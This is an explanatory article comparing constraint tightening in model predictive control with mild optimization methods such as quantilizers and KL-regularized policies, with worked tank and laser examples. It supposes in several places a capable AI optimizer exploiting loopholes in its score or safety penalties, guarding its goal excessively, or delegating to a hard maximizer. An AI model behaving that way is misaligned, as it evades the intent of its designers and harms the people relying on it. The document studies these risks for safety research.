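# Whether constraint tightening counts as mild optimization

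## What do constraint tightening and mild optimization mean?

Constraint tightening is a technique from control engineering for keeping a machine or a chemical plant within its limits when predictions about it may be wrong. The engineer makes a limit stricter by a margin based on the assumed uncertainty, and the controller then chooses the best plan within the stricter limit. Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is the idea from AI safety research that a system should pursue its goal without maximizing its score. Both address the same problem. An optimizer works from an imperfect model of the world or estimate of value, and a search for the best option tends to select options that the model or estimate gets wrong. It is not obvious whether constraint tightening is a form of mild optimization.

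### A process kept below its limit

In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026), Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky study a laser that moves over a steel plate along a fixed path, as in metal 3D printing. The peak surface temperature should stay between 760 and 800 kelvin (K), since exceeding the upper limit risks damaging the material. The controller can change only the laser's power, between 0 and 20 watts. Using a method called model predictive control, it plans the next five power settings, applies the first, measures the temperature and plans again.

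The objective, or score, is the number that an optimizer tries to make large. Engineers often write it with the sign reversed, as a cost to make small. Here the cost adds up the power used, the jumps in power from one step to the next and, with a weight a million times that on power, any shortfall below 760 K. The feasible set consists of the plans that the constraints permit: power sequences within the laser's range whose predicted peak stays at or below 800 K. Writing *x* for a plan, *F* for the feasible set and *S* for the score, the controller looks for

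$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in F} S(x),$$

the plan in *F* with the highest score. An optimizer that always takes the highest-scoring permitted option is a hard maximizer.

Whether a plan belongs to *F* depends on future temperatures, which the controller has to predict. A full physical simulation is far too slow to run while the laser is moving, so the controller uses a small neural network trained to imitate it. The difference between such a model's predictions and the true values is called model error. One version of the network, trained only on smooth paths, predicted a peak 91 K too low at a sharp reversal, where the laser re-enters metal it has just heated. Training data with more corners cut that error to 1.4 K. To allow for the remaining error, Halilovic and colleagues tightened the upper bound by 13 K, so the controller may choose only plans with a predicted peak of at most 787 K. A plan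 that runs up to 13 K hotter than predicted then still respects the true limit of 800 K. The true temperature stayed below 800 K on every path they tested, though the tests used a detailed simulation instead of a real plate.

Chemical engineers call the same technique "back-off". *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes it as building a model that ignores uncertainty, then tightening the constraints enough that the real plant stays within the original limits if the model stays within the tightened ones. Some methods make the margin large enough to cover every disturbance in an assumed set. Others use chance constraints, which require only that the limit hold with a stated probability.

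Optimization makes a margin necessary because the best plan often lies at a limit. The economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where constraints intersect, according to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, and at such a point even a small error in the wrong direction causes a violation. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), a predictive controller without a margin had a 66% probability of violating the constraints on a reactor that had to stay below 420 K and within its volume limit.

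The margin can reduce performance. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) treats an antibody production process in which the most profitable level of one product characteristic, 35%, is also its lower limit, so a larger margin moves the process further from the optimum. The paper recommends adapting the margin to minimize the combined losses from violations and reduced performance.

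### Where the error sits

The laser example could involve several kinds of error. An error in the objective means that the score rewards the wrong thing. If smooth, low power produced weaker parts, the controller would keep making them even though every temperature reading looked fine. An error in the predicted dynamics means that a plan's result differs from the model's prediction, as with the 91 K at the corner. The constraint itself may also be wrong, which even a perfect thermal model would not fix. For example, this steel may already be damaged at 780 K, or the damage may depend on how fast the metal cools and hardly at all on its peak temperature.

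Control engineers usually take the objective as given and worry about the dynamics. AI safety researchers tend to worry more about the objective, because it is usually an estimate of what people want, and nobody has a reliable way to write that down. A comparison of the two fields can therefore credit a method with protecting against an error it doesn't address.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors would do less harm if the optimizer's choice had nothing to do with them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that selection ties the two together even when every estimate is unbiased, that is, correct on average. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value is overestimated. (A statistics blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), traces the name to their paper.)

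Take 1,000 options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. A hard maximizer picks the highest estimate, which in this case is simply the largest of 1,000 random errors. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of *n* such draws:

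$$E[\max] \approx \bigl(0.2069 \,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\bigr)^4.$$

For *n* = 1,000, the winning estimate averages 3.24, but the option the optimizer picks is worth zero. Large overestimates are typical, since the winning estimate falls below 2.5 in only about one repetition in 500.

The gap widens as the optimizer examines more options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten, and the formula above gives 4.87 for a million. The growth slows but does not stop, so an optimizer that is more capable, in the sense of examining more options, should expect a larger difference between the estimated and actual value of the option it chooses.

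The general proof takes two steps. Call the chosen option *c* and the truly best option *b*. The estimate for *c* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, or the optimizer would not have chosen it, while the true value of *c* is at most that of *b*. Hence

$$\text{estimate}(c) - \text{value}(c) \;\ge\; \text{estimate}(b) - \text{value}(b).$$

The truly best option does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side must average zero or more. This argument does not require a normal distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the same optimistic bias for decisions chosen from a feasible set using sample data, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

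The overestimate is worst when all the options have equal true values. When the true values differ, the option with the highest estimate is more often the one that is actually best, and the overestimate shrinks. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures from the original paper that had made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the optimizer picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.07. Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse, since an error common to all the estimates moves them together and doesn't change their ranking.

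In the example with 1,000 worthless options, the optimizer's choice was disappointing but did no damage, because every alternative was worth zero too. The damage comes when errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 have errors ten times as large as the rest. The option with the highest estimate then comes from those ten about 99 times in 100. Even if each of the ten is truly worse than the others by five times the standard deviation of the others' errors, one of them still wins about nine times in ten, so the optimizer usually picks a worse option because its estimate is less reliable.

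*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats the optimizer's curse as one of several failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The curse is the least severe of these failures. For example, someone who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a decent team that plays somewhat worse than its height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization reaches options outside the range in which the score and the goal were correlated. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, because it doesn't reach those options.

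Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this removes the predictable disappointment if the prior is sound, but they point out that the calculation is often intractable and that the prior may not describe the world accurately. They are more doubtful about options that an optimizer has selected because they look good under that prior.

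A similar selection happens at a constraint. Suppose 1,000 laser plans would all peak at 805 K, and the model's prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 K. About 160 of the plans will have a predicted peak below 800 K and enter the feasible set, where the optimizer may choose any of them, even though they would all break the 800 K limit. If the bound were 787 K, probably none would enter. Selecting an option because the model wrongly scores it well or wrongly classes it as safe is called model exploitation, and it requires no intent. The laser controller showed a related effect. Two networks with nearly identical errors in offline tests behaved very differently when used for control, because the tests seldom sampled the conditions in which the controller then spent its time.

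### Painting one car pink

Mild optimization grew out of worries about the objective. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists research problems for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that carries out limited, short-term goals set by its users. Its running example is a system that can paint cars pink without converting everything within its reach into pink cars. A mild optimizer, as Yudkowsky informally defines it, paints one car pink when asked and then stops. It doesn't try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A short wiki entry by plex and TurnTrout (2020) describes mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law by having an agent pursue its goal in a "milder" fashion instead of maximizing a fixed objective.

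Capping the score does not achieve this. Suppose the system earns 1 point if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain of success, and a plan with a 99.99% chance beats one with a 99.9% chance, so a hard maximizer keeps going. It adds a second coat of paint, then spare cars, then guards around the cars. If the rule instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, the system can stop after one car, but it can also choose the plan with the guards, which easily clears the threshold. Mildness therefore has to come from how the agent chooses among plans, not from a modest-looking goal.

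Mild optimization is desirable because strong optimization can exploit any flaw in a specification. Suppose the designers add a penalty for side effects, and the penalty has a loophole. A weak search will probably never find it, but a strong one may choose a plan that scores well only because of it. With mild optimization, safety would depend less on the penalty, or any other safety measure in the system, being free of flaws. Yudkowsky regards mild optimization as a second line of defence, and designers should still repair the flaws they know of.

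The definition is informal and has proved harder to formalize than to state. Demski and Garrabrant describe one candidate, the quantilizer, as a formal version of "optimize this some, but don't optimize too much". It samples from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. The closely related KL-regularized policy incurs a penalty for departing from such a distribution. A mild agent might also build a hard maximizer to do its work, which would defeat the purpose of making the agent mild.

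### Classification and protection

It is unclear whether a hard maximizer in a smaller feasible set is a mild optimizer, because "as high as possible" could refer to the original set of options or the smaller one. Measured against the original limit of 800 K, the laser controller does hold back, since it gives up any gain that only plans with predicted peaks between 787 and 800 K could bring. Among the remaining plans, it maximizes as hard as before. A quantilizer, which is a mild method, is also provably a full maximizer under a constraint on its distribution of actions, so it is not enough to say that constraint tightening shrinks the feasible set while mild methods soften the objective.

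The other question is which approach stops a capable optimizer from exploiting model error. The answer could be different, because a controller might fail every reasonable test of mildness and still be safe if its margins cover the errors that matter. There is also a risk that a mild agent might do harm, if its trusted distribution already contains harmful actions that score well.

Proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees raise both questions. They borrow from control engineering the practice of verifying behaviour against a model, and the guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) holds only relative to a "world model" of how the AI system affects its surroundings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models among its research directions but says they are still hard to build. A capable optimizer working under such a guarantee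 could therefore find plans that are safe in the model but unsafe in the world.

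## How does constraint tightening work, and how hard does the controller still optimize?

Engineers usually apply constraint tightening inside model predictive control (MPC), the method the laser controller uses. An MPC controller plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first one, then measures and plans again. Each plan starts from the measured state of the plant, which is the set of quantities that determine how it will behave next, such as a temperature or a position and a speed. A model predicts the states that would follow each candidate sequence of inputs over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. An optimization algorithm searches for the highest-scoring sequence among those whose predicted states and inputs respect every limit.

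For a horizon of *N* steps, the problem is

$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} S(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; x_k\in X,\;\; u_k\in U,$$

where *f* is the model, *X* the set of permitted states and *U* the set of permitted inputs. Most versions add a score and a constraint for the final state, to account for what happens after the horizon ends.

Nominal MPC solves this problem as though the predictions were exact. Repeated measurement corrects many errors after they occur, but when the system is at a limit, the correction comes too late to prevent a violation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore distinguishes robust MPC, which plans for an assumed set of disturbances, from re-solving a nominal problem more often.

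### A tube around the plan

Consider a water tank with level *x*. At each step a pump changes the level by *u*, at most 0.5 in either direction, and an unpredictable inflow or leak changes it by *w*:

$$x^+ = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1, \qquad x \le 1.$$

Here *x*⁺ is the level one step later. The disturbance set is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and the score rewards a high level.

The controller plans with a nominal level *z*, which follows the same equation without the disturbance: *z*⁺ = *z* + *v*, where *v* is the planned pumping. If the pump simply carried out the plan, the deviations would accumulate, by up to 0.1 per step. A ten-step plan would then need a margin of 1.0, the whole height of the tank. Feedback prevents this by correcting the pumping according to the measured deviation. Suppose that the pump removes half of the deviation at each step:

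$$u = v - \tfrac12 (x - z).$$

Subtraction shows that the error *e* = *x* − *z* follows *e*⁺ = ½*e* + *w*. If the error is at most 0.2 in size, the next one is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An error that starts within this range therefore stays there for any disturbances within their own range. Control engineers call such a range a robust invariant set. The real level always lies within 0.2 of the nominal one, in a band around the plan that they call a tube.

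Keeping the nominal level *z* at or below 0.8 therefore keeps *x* at or below 1. The pump also needs up to 0.1 of its 0.5 capacity for corrections, so the planned pumping may use only 0.4.

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, give the general construction for linear systems with several states and inputs. The real and nominal systems are

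$$x^+ = Ax+Bu+w, \qquad z^+ = Az+Bv,$$

where *A* and *B* are matrices and *w* may be any element of a bounded set *W*. With linear feedback *u* = *v* + *K*(*x* − *z*), the error obeys *e*⁺ = (*A* + *BK*)*e* + *w*. (Their own feedback law is somewhat more general than this.) The designer looks for a set *R* that the error cannot leave, and replaces the original constraints by

$$z \in X \ominus R, \qquad v \in U \ominus KR.$$

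The symbol ⊖ stands for a subtraction of sets. The set *X* ⊖ *R* contains the points that stay in *X* no matter which element of *R* is added to them. In the tank example, it lowers the limit from 1 to 0.8.

The margins can be large. The main example in Raković and Mayne's paper has two states, with limits of 1.85 and 2, and an input limit of 2.4. The feedback matrix printed in the paper implies that the error can reach 0.925 in one state and 1 in the other. The margins therefore remove half of each state limit, and the controller must reserve 37% of the input range for corrections, even though the feedback was already optimized to keep the tube small.

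### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has the following form, where *P*(*x*) stands for the set of plans that the tightened constraints permit from state *x*:

$$\forall (z,v)\in P(x),\;\; \forall w_0,\dots,w_{N-1}\in W,\;\; \forall k: \quad x_k \in X \;\text{ and }\; u_k\in U.$$

Under every permitted plan and every sequence of disturbances from the assumed set, the real states and inputs stay within the original limits at every step of the horizon. Raković and Mayne state the result for the optimal plan and add that it also holds for any other permitted plan. The proof repeats the tank argument. If the error lies in *R* now, it also lies in *R* at the next step, and the nominal state is far enough from the limit that the error cannot push the real state past it.

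The guarantee holds for every permitted plan as long as the disturbances come from *W*, regardless of the plan's score or how the controller found it. This matters for a capable optimizer because neither a wrong score nor a more thorough search can defeat the guarantee. If the disturbances fall outside *W*, the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee would be of little use if the controller could reach a state from which it had no permitted plan. This can happen in nominal MPC because, with no margin, a disturbance can push the tank from 1 to 1.05, and the next plan must then start from a measured level that already breaks its constraint. A controller has recursive feasibility if having a permitted plan now ensures that it will have one at the next step. In the tank, the nominal level can stay at 0.8. The real level will be between 0.6 and 1, within 0.2 of the nominal level, so this plan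 remains permitted. In general, the designer requires the plan to end in a region where a known control law could keep the nominal state indefinitely. The rest of the old plan, extended by that law, is then a permitted plan at the next step.

Zanon and Gros (2021), in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, trace most versions of tube MPC to two lines of work. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) use a constant margin, as in the tank example so far. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001) instead start each plan at the measured state, where the error is zero, and let the margin grow along the horizon. In the tank, the margin would be 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, approaching 0.2. Zanon and Gros prove that every plan the constant margin permits has a permitted counterpart under the growing margin, but the reverse is not always true. If a controller rewards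 a high level and replans at every step, only the first step of each plan takes effect, so it would keep aiming for 0.9 under the growing margin but 0.8 under the constant one. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a growing margin for mobile robots that have to avoid obstacles.

### The objective stays the same

This construction contains no instruction to optimize less. Zanon and Gros write that in tube MPC only the constraints are robust, and the controller minimizes "some form of nominal cost". *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues, 2022) also calculates the cost from a prediction without disturbances. It changes the limit *b* to *b* − *t*, where *t* is the margin, and keeps the form of the cost used in ordinary MPC.

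Within the tightened limits, the controller is a hard maximizer. If the score rewards a high level, the controller raises the nominal level to exactly 0.8 and keeps it there, rather than stopping at 0.75 for extra safety. A better optimization algorithm would find 0.8 faster or more precisely, and it would choose a strange pumping schedule over a familiar one if the strange one scored slightly higher.

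For some objectives, the margin doesn't change the controller's choice. If the score is highest at a level of 0.5, the controller aims for 0.5 whether the limit is 1 or 0.8. Tightening changes the choice only when the original optimum lies in the part that the margin removes. This is usual for scores that measure profit or speed. When the score and all the constraints are linear, a bounded problem always has an optimum on the boundary of the feasible set, and no optimum lies in the interior unless the score is constant.

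One type of tightening does influence which plans look attractive. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, treat plants whose disturbances depend on the state and the input. The controller predicts the size of the tube, *s*, together with the state:

$$s_{k+1} = \rho\, s_k + w_k, \qquad g_j(x_k,u_k) + c_j s_k \le 0.$$

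Here *ρ* < 1 is the rate at which feedback shrinks the error, *w*ₖ is now a bound on the uncertainty at the planned point, and *c*ⱼ converts the tube size into a margin for the constraint *g*ⱼ ≤ 0. A plan that enters a poorly understood region must therefore stay farther from the limits. In the tank, raising the disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.15 would raise the margin from 0.2 to 0.3. The method also caps the uncertainty allowed at each step of a plan, so the controller avoids highly uncertain regions even when no ordinary limit is near, although the score still contains no term for caution.

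For nonlinear plants, the margin often depends on the plan. In *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, Leister and Koeln (2024) approximate the dynamics with a linear model around a reference trajectory, so their tube has to cover the approximation error as well as outside disturbances. A new trajectory changes the linear model and its error, so their controller alternates between computing the plan and computing the margins. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) applies a similar scheme to racing cars.

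### Limits that hold with a stated probability

A worst-case margin requires a bound on the disturbance. Many models of noise have none, the normal (Gaussian) distribution among them, and then no finite margin can rule out a violation. A chance constraint asks for less, since it permits a violation with a probability of up to *ε*:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(g(x_k,u_k)\le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Charnes and Cooper set out this approach in operations research in 1959, under the name chance-constrained programming. Stochastic MPC uses chance constraints in the control loop.

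Suppose that the tank's disturbance is now Gaussian, independent from step to step, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The feedback is the same as before, so the long-run standard deviation of the error, *σ*, satisfies

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac14\sigma^2 + 0.05^2, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.058.$$

A normal variable stays below 1.645 standard deviations above its mean with 95% probability. A 95% limit at each step therefore needs a margin of 1.645 × 0.058 ≈ 0.095, and the nominal level may rise to 0.905. The chance constraint becomes an ordinary tightened constraint with a smaller margin. The score is again unchanged, and if it rewards a high level, the controller sets the nominal level to exactly 0.905.

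At that level, the tank exceeds its limit in about one step in 20 over the long run, which is the full 5% that the constraint permits. If the score peaked at 0.5 instead, violations would be extremely rare under the same constraint. The stated risk is only an upper bound for an arbitrary plan, but an optimizer that scores higher by taking more risk will take as much as the constraint allows.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a limit on each step doesn't automatically give a joint guarantee over the whole run. Over 20 steps, the tank at 0.905 has one violation on average, and the chance of at least one is more than half. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the run. The simplest way to meet it is to divide the allowed risk among the steps, because the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the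 probabilities for the separate steps. For a joint 95% limit, each of the 20 steps may then have a risk of 0.25%, which requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations.

| Requirement in the tank example | Margin | Highest nominal level |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal MPC) | 0 | 1.000 |
| Limit holds for every disturbance up to 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Gaussian disturbance, 95% at each step | 0.095 | 0.905 |
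| Gaussian disturbance, 95% over 20 steps, equal shares | 0.162 | 0.838 |

These margins depend on different assumptions about the disturbance. A Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 exceeds 0.1 in size about 5% of the time, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to it. A nominal level of 0.8 would still keep the risk at each step to about 0.03%. Stochastic MPC depends on having the right probabilities, and some methods estimate them from samples instead of assuming a distribution.

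### Where the risk goes

Equal shares are rarely the best way to divide a joint risk allowance. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, let the optimizer choose the shares. The upper stage of their method assigns a share of the risk to each constraint, and the lower stage finds the best control sequence under the resulting tightened constraints. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) points out that with *M* constraints and *N* steps there are *NM* shares to choose. Several earlier methods for that paper's problem fixed the shares in advance to simplify the calculation.

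Suppose the tank runs for two steps with a joint allowance of 5%, and a high level earns ten times as much in the first step as in the second. The plan can set the two nominal levels separately, and the error has its long-run standard deviation in both steps. Equal shares of 2.5% limit both levels to 0.887. The best division gives about 4.7% to the first step and 0.3% to the second, which moves the limits to 0.903 and 0.843. This reduces the score lost to the margins by about 10% compared with equal shares. At the optimum, a little extra risk would bring the same gain in either step.

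Ono and Williams illustrate the trade-off between risk and reward with a race car, which can turn a corner faster by taking a more difficult path. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ayton and Levine, 2016), an introduction written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a similar car with a safety margin along the walls of the track. If cutting close to a wall saves time only at the corner, an optimizer with a fixed risk allowance will keep the car well away from the walls elsewhere and take most of the risk at the corner. Risk allocation therefore optimizes the margins too. The total risk stays within its limit, but unless the designer sets separate limits for particular points, it concentrates where it saves the most time, which may also be where a crash would do the most damage.

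An engineer can also move a chance constraint into the objective. In later work on planning spacecraft landings, Ono replaces a joint chance constraint with a somewhat stricter limit on the expected number of violations. The planner can then add this expected number to the objective as a weighted penalty and search for the weight at which the plan meets the limit. Whether a method restricts the feasible set or changes the objective can therefore depend on how the engineer writes the problem.

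### Control for the worst-case score

Min-max MPC changes the objective as well as the constraints. It looks for the plan whose score is best under the least favourable disturbances:

$$\max_{u}\;\min_{w\in W}\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} S(x_k,u_k),$$

while also requiring every limit to hold for all disturbances in the set. Suppose that two plans both satisfy the tightened constraints. One scores 10 in the nominal prediction but could fall to 2, and the other scores 8 and could fall to 6. A tube controller chooses the plan with the nominal 10, and a min-max controller chooses the plan that is sure of at least 6. In the tank the two methods agree if the score is simply the level, because the worst case lowers every plan's score by the same amount.

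A min-max controller is more cautious about the score than a tube controller, because it gives up nominal performance that the tube controller would take. It is still a hard maximizer, since it always selects the plan with the highest worst-case score. *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins* (2025) criticizes min-max methods for solutions so conservative that they restrict the operation of the plant. Computation is also an obstacle, because the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With only two possible disturbances per step, a horizon of 20 steps has more than a million sequences. *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025), a survey of methods for linear systems, cites this growth as a limit on the practical use of scenario-based min-max control and describes tube MPC as a popular alternative.

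### Current practice

Mayne (2015), who helped to develop tube MPC, argued that some proposals for robust and stochastic MPC were too complex and computationally demanding for industrial use. According to Houska and colleagues, he suggested that the natural robustness of nominal MPC may suffice for many applications. Houska and colleagues consider the criticism partly valid for scenario-based methods, but note that efficient forms of robust MPC have since appeared. Köhler and colleagues point out that the natural robustness of nominal MPC can be arbitrarily small or absent when the state has hard limits, which is a reason to keep an explicit margin. Simple margins can also be used on modest hardware. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) includes back-off parameters in a controller designed for such systems.

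Much recent research aims to make the margin smaller. Houska and colleagues describe a progression from rigid tubes, which have a fixed shape and size, to homothetic tubes, which the optimizer can scale at each step, and elastic tubes, whose sides it can move separately. Parsi and colleagues choose the feedback that minimizes overall tightening, to make the controller's feasible set as large as possible. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) also looks for the smallest sufficient margin, on the grounds that tightening usually harms performance.

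These engineers treat the margin as an unwanted result of uncertainty, to be reduced as knowledge improves. The controller in *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) learns about the plant's unknown parameters while it runs and relaxes the tightening as the uncertainty shrinks. If a similar method established that the tank's disturbances never exceed 0.05, the margin would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and a controller whose objective rewards a high level would raise its planned level from 0.8 to 0.9.

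## How do quantilizers and KL-regularized policies limit optimization?

Quantilizers and KL-regularized policies both start with a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution, and shift probability towards higher-scoring actions. The base distribution might describe what a person would do in the same situation. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, compares a quantilizer based on human actions to a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Developers use KL regularization far more widely, mainly to train language models.

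### Sampling from the top fraction

Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *S*(*a*) for its score. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until they hold a fraction *q* of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.1 it samples from the top 10%. The formal definition in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, amounts to

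$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the threshold},\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the threshold},\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.}\end{cases}$$

In the middle case, one action straddles the edge of the top fraction. Suppose *q* is 0.1, the actions above the threshold have a total base probability of 0.08, and the action at the threshold has a base probability of 0.05. The quantilizer then gives the actions above the threshold a total probability of 0.8 and the action at the threshold the remaining 0.2.

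At *q* = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a hard maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under that distribution.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Above the threshold the factor is exactly 1/*q*, and below it the probability is zero. At the threshold, the action and everything ranked above it together hold at least *q* of the base probability, because otherwise the threshold would lie lower. The part of *q* that the higher-ranked actions leave over is therefore at most *D*(*a*), and dividing by *q* gives the same limit. For every action,

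$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

A bound on expected cost follows in one line. Let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The expected cost of a 10% quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 1% quantilizer is at most 100 times.

The definition of the quantilizer doesn't include the cost *c*, so nobody has to model the cost or even know that it exists. The inequality holds for every non-negative cost. If ordinary behaviour causes an average of $20 of damage per decision, a 10% quantilizer causes at most $200 on average, even if its score ignores damage completely. The quantilizer does need a base distribution whose expected cost is still acceptable when multiplied by 1/*q*, whereas a tube controller needs a disturbance set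 that contains the real disturbances.

The bound also limits the risk that a mild agent will build a hard maximizer to do its work. If people would delegate a task to such a system once in a million decisions, a 10% quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

The bound depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that half of the actions in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so that they cancel on average. If the harmful half scores higher, a 50% quantilizer takes only harmful actions. Its expected harm doubles from 50 to 100, as the bound allows, but the benefits that offset the harm are gone. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, noting that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Carey proves that if the hidden part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily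 bad, only imitating the base distribution exactly preserves a guarantee.

### Paying for distance from the base distribution

A KL-regularized policy may choose any distribution over actions, but it pays for moving away from the base distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance as an average log density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}.$$

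It is zero when the policy *π* equals the base distribution and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D),$$

where *β* is a positive number that sets the price of one nat in units of score.

This problem has an exact solution. Consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{D(a)\,e^{S(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a D(a)\,e^{S(a)/\beta},$$

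where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives *S*(*a*) = *β* log(*π*\*(*a*)/*D*(*a*)) + *β* log *Z*. Inserting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof along these lines. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

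If one action scores *β* more than another, the policy multiplies its relative probability by *e*, about 2.7. A lead of 5*β* multiplies it by 148, and a lead of 10*β* by about 22,000. The policy stays near the base distribution when *β* is large and approaches hard maximization as *β* shrinks. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy for a language model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text.

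An action with zero base probability keeps zero probability under any *β*. This rarely excludes anything in a language model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such models usually give every possible next word fragment some probability, although whole texts can be extremely unlikely.

The penalty has to depend on the policy's own probabilities. If an agent instead adds a multiple of log *D*(*a*) to each score and takes the action with the highest total, it is still a hard maximizer when all actions are equally likely under the base distribution, because the added term is the same for every action. Carey shows that when actions form a continuum, any method that picks a single action by weighing score against imitation can incur unlimited hidden losses.

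The designer can also fix a KL budget *κ* and maximize the score within it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[S] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)\le \kappa.$$

For any *β*, the penalized policy solves this problem with *κ* set to its own divergence. If another policy scored higher without diverging further, it would also have a higher *J*, so *π*\* would not be the best. Lowering *β* therefore corresponds to a larger budget. However, multiplying every score by ten makes a fixed *β* in effect ten times weaker, while the policy under a fixed budget stays the same. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes it as common to compare training algorithms at a fixed KL distance from the initial model.

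### One disastrous action among 1,000

Suppose the base distribution chooses among 1,000 actions with equal probability. One is disastrous, and the score wrongly ranks it first. The other 999 are harmless and have equal scores.

A hard maximizer takes the disastrous action with certainty. A 10% quantilizer samples from the equivalent of 100 actions, one of which is the disaster, so it takes it with probability 1%. For a KL-regularized policy, the answer depends on how far the disaster's score exceeds the others. If the gap is Δ, the probability is

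$$p = \frac{e^{\Delta/\beta}}{e^{\Delta/\beta}+999}.$$

| Policy | Probability of the disaster | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 10 |
| 1% quantilizer | 10% | 100 |
| KL-regularized, gap of *β* | 0.27% | 2.7 |
| KL-regularized, gap of 5*β* | 13% | 129 |
| KL-regularized, gap of 10*β* | 96% | 957 |
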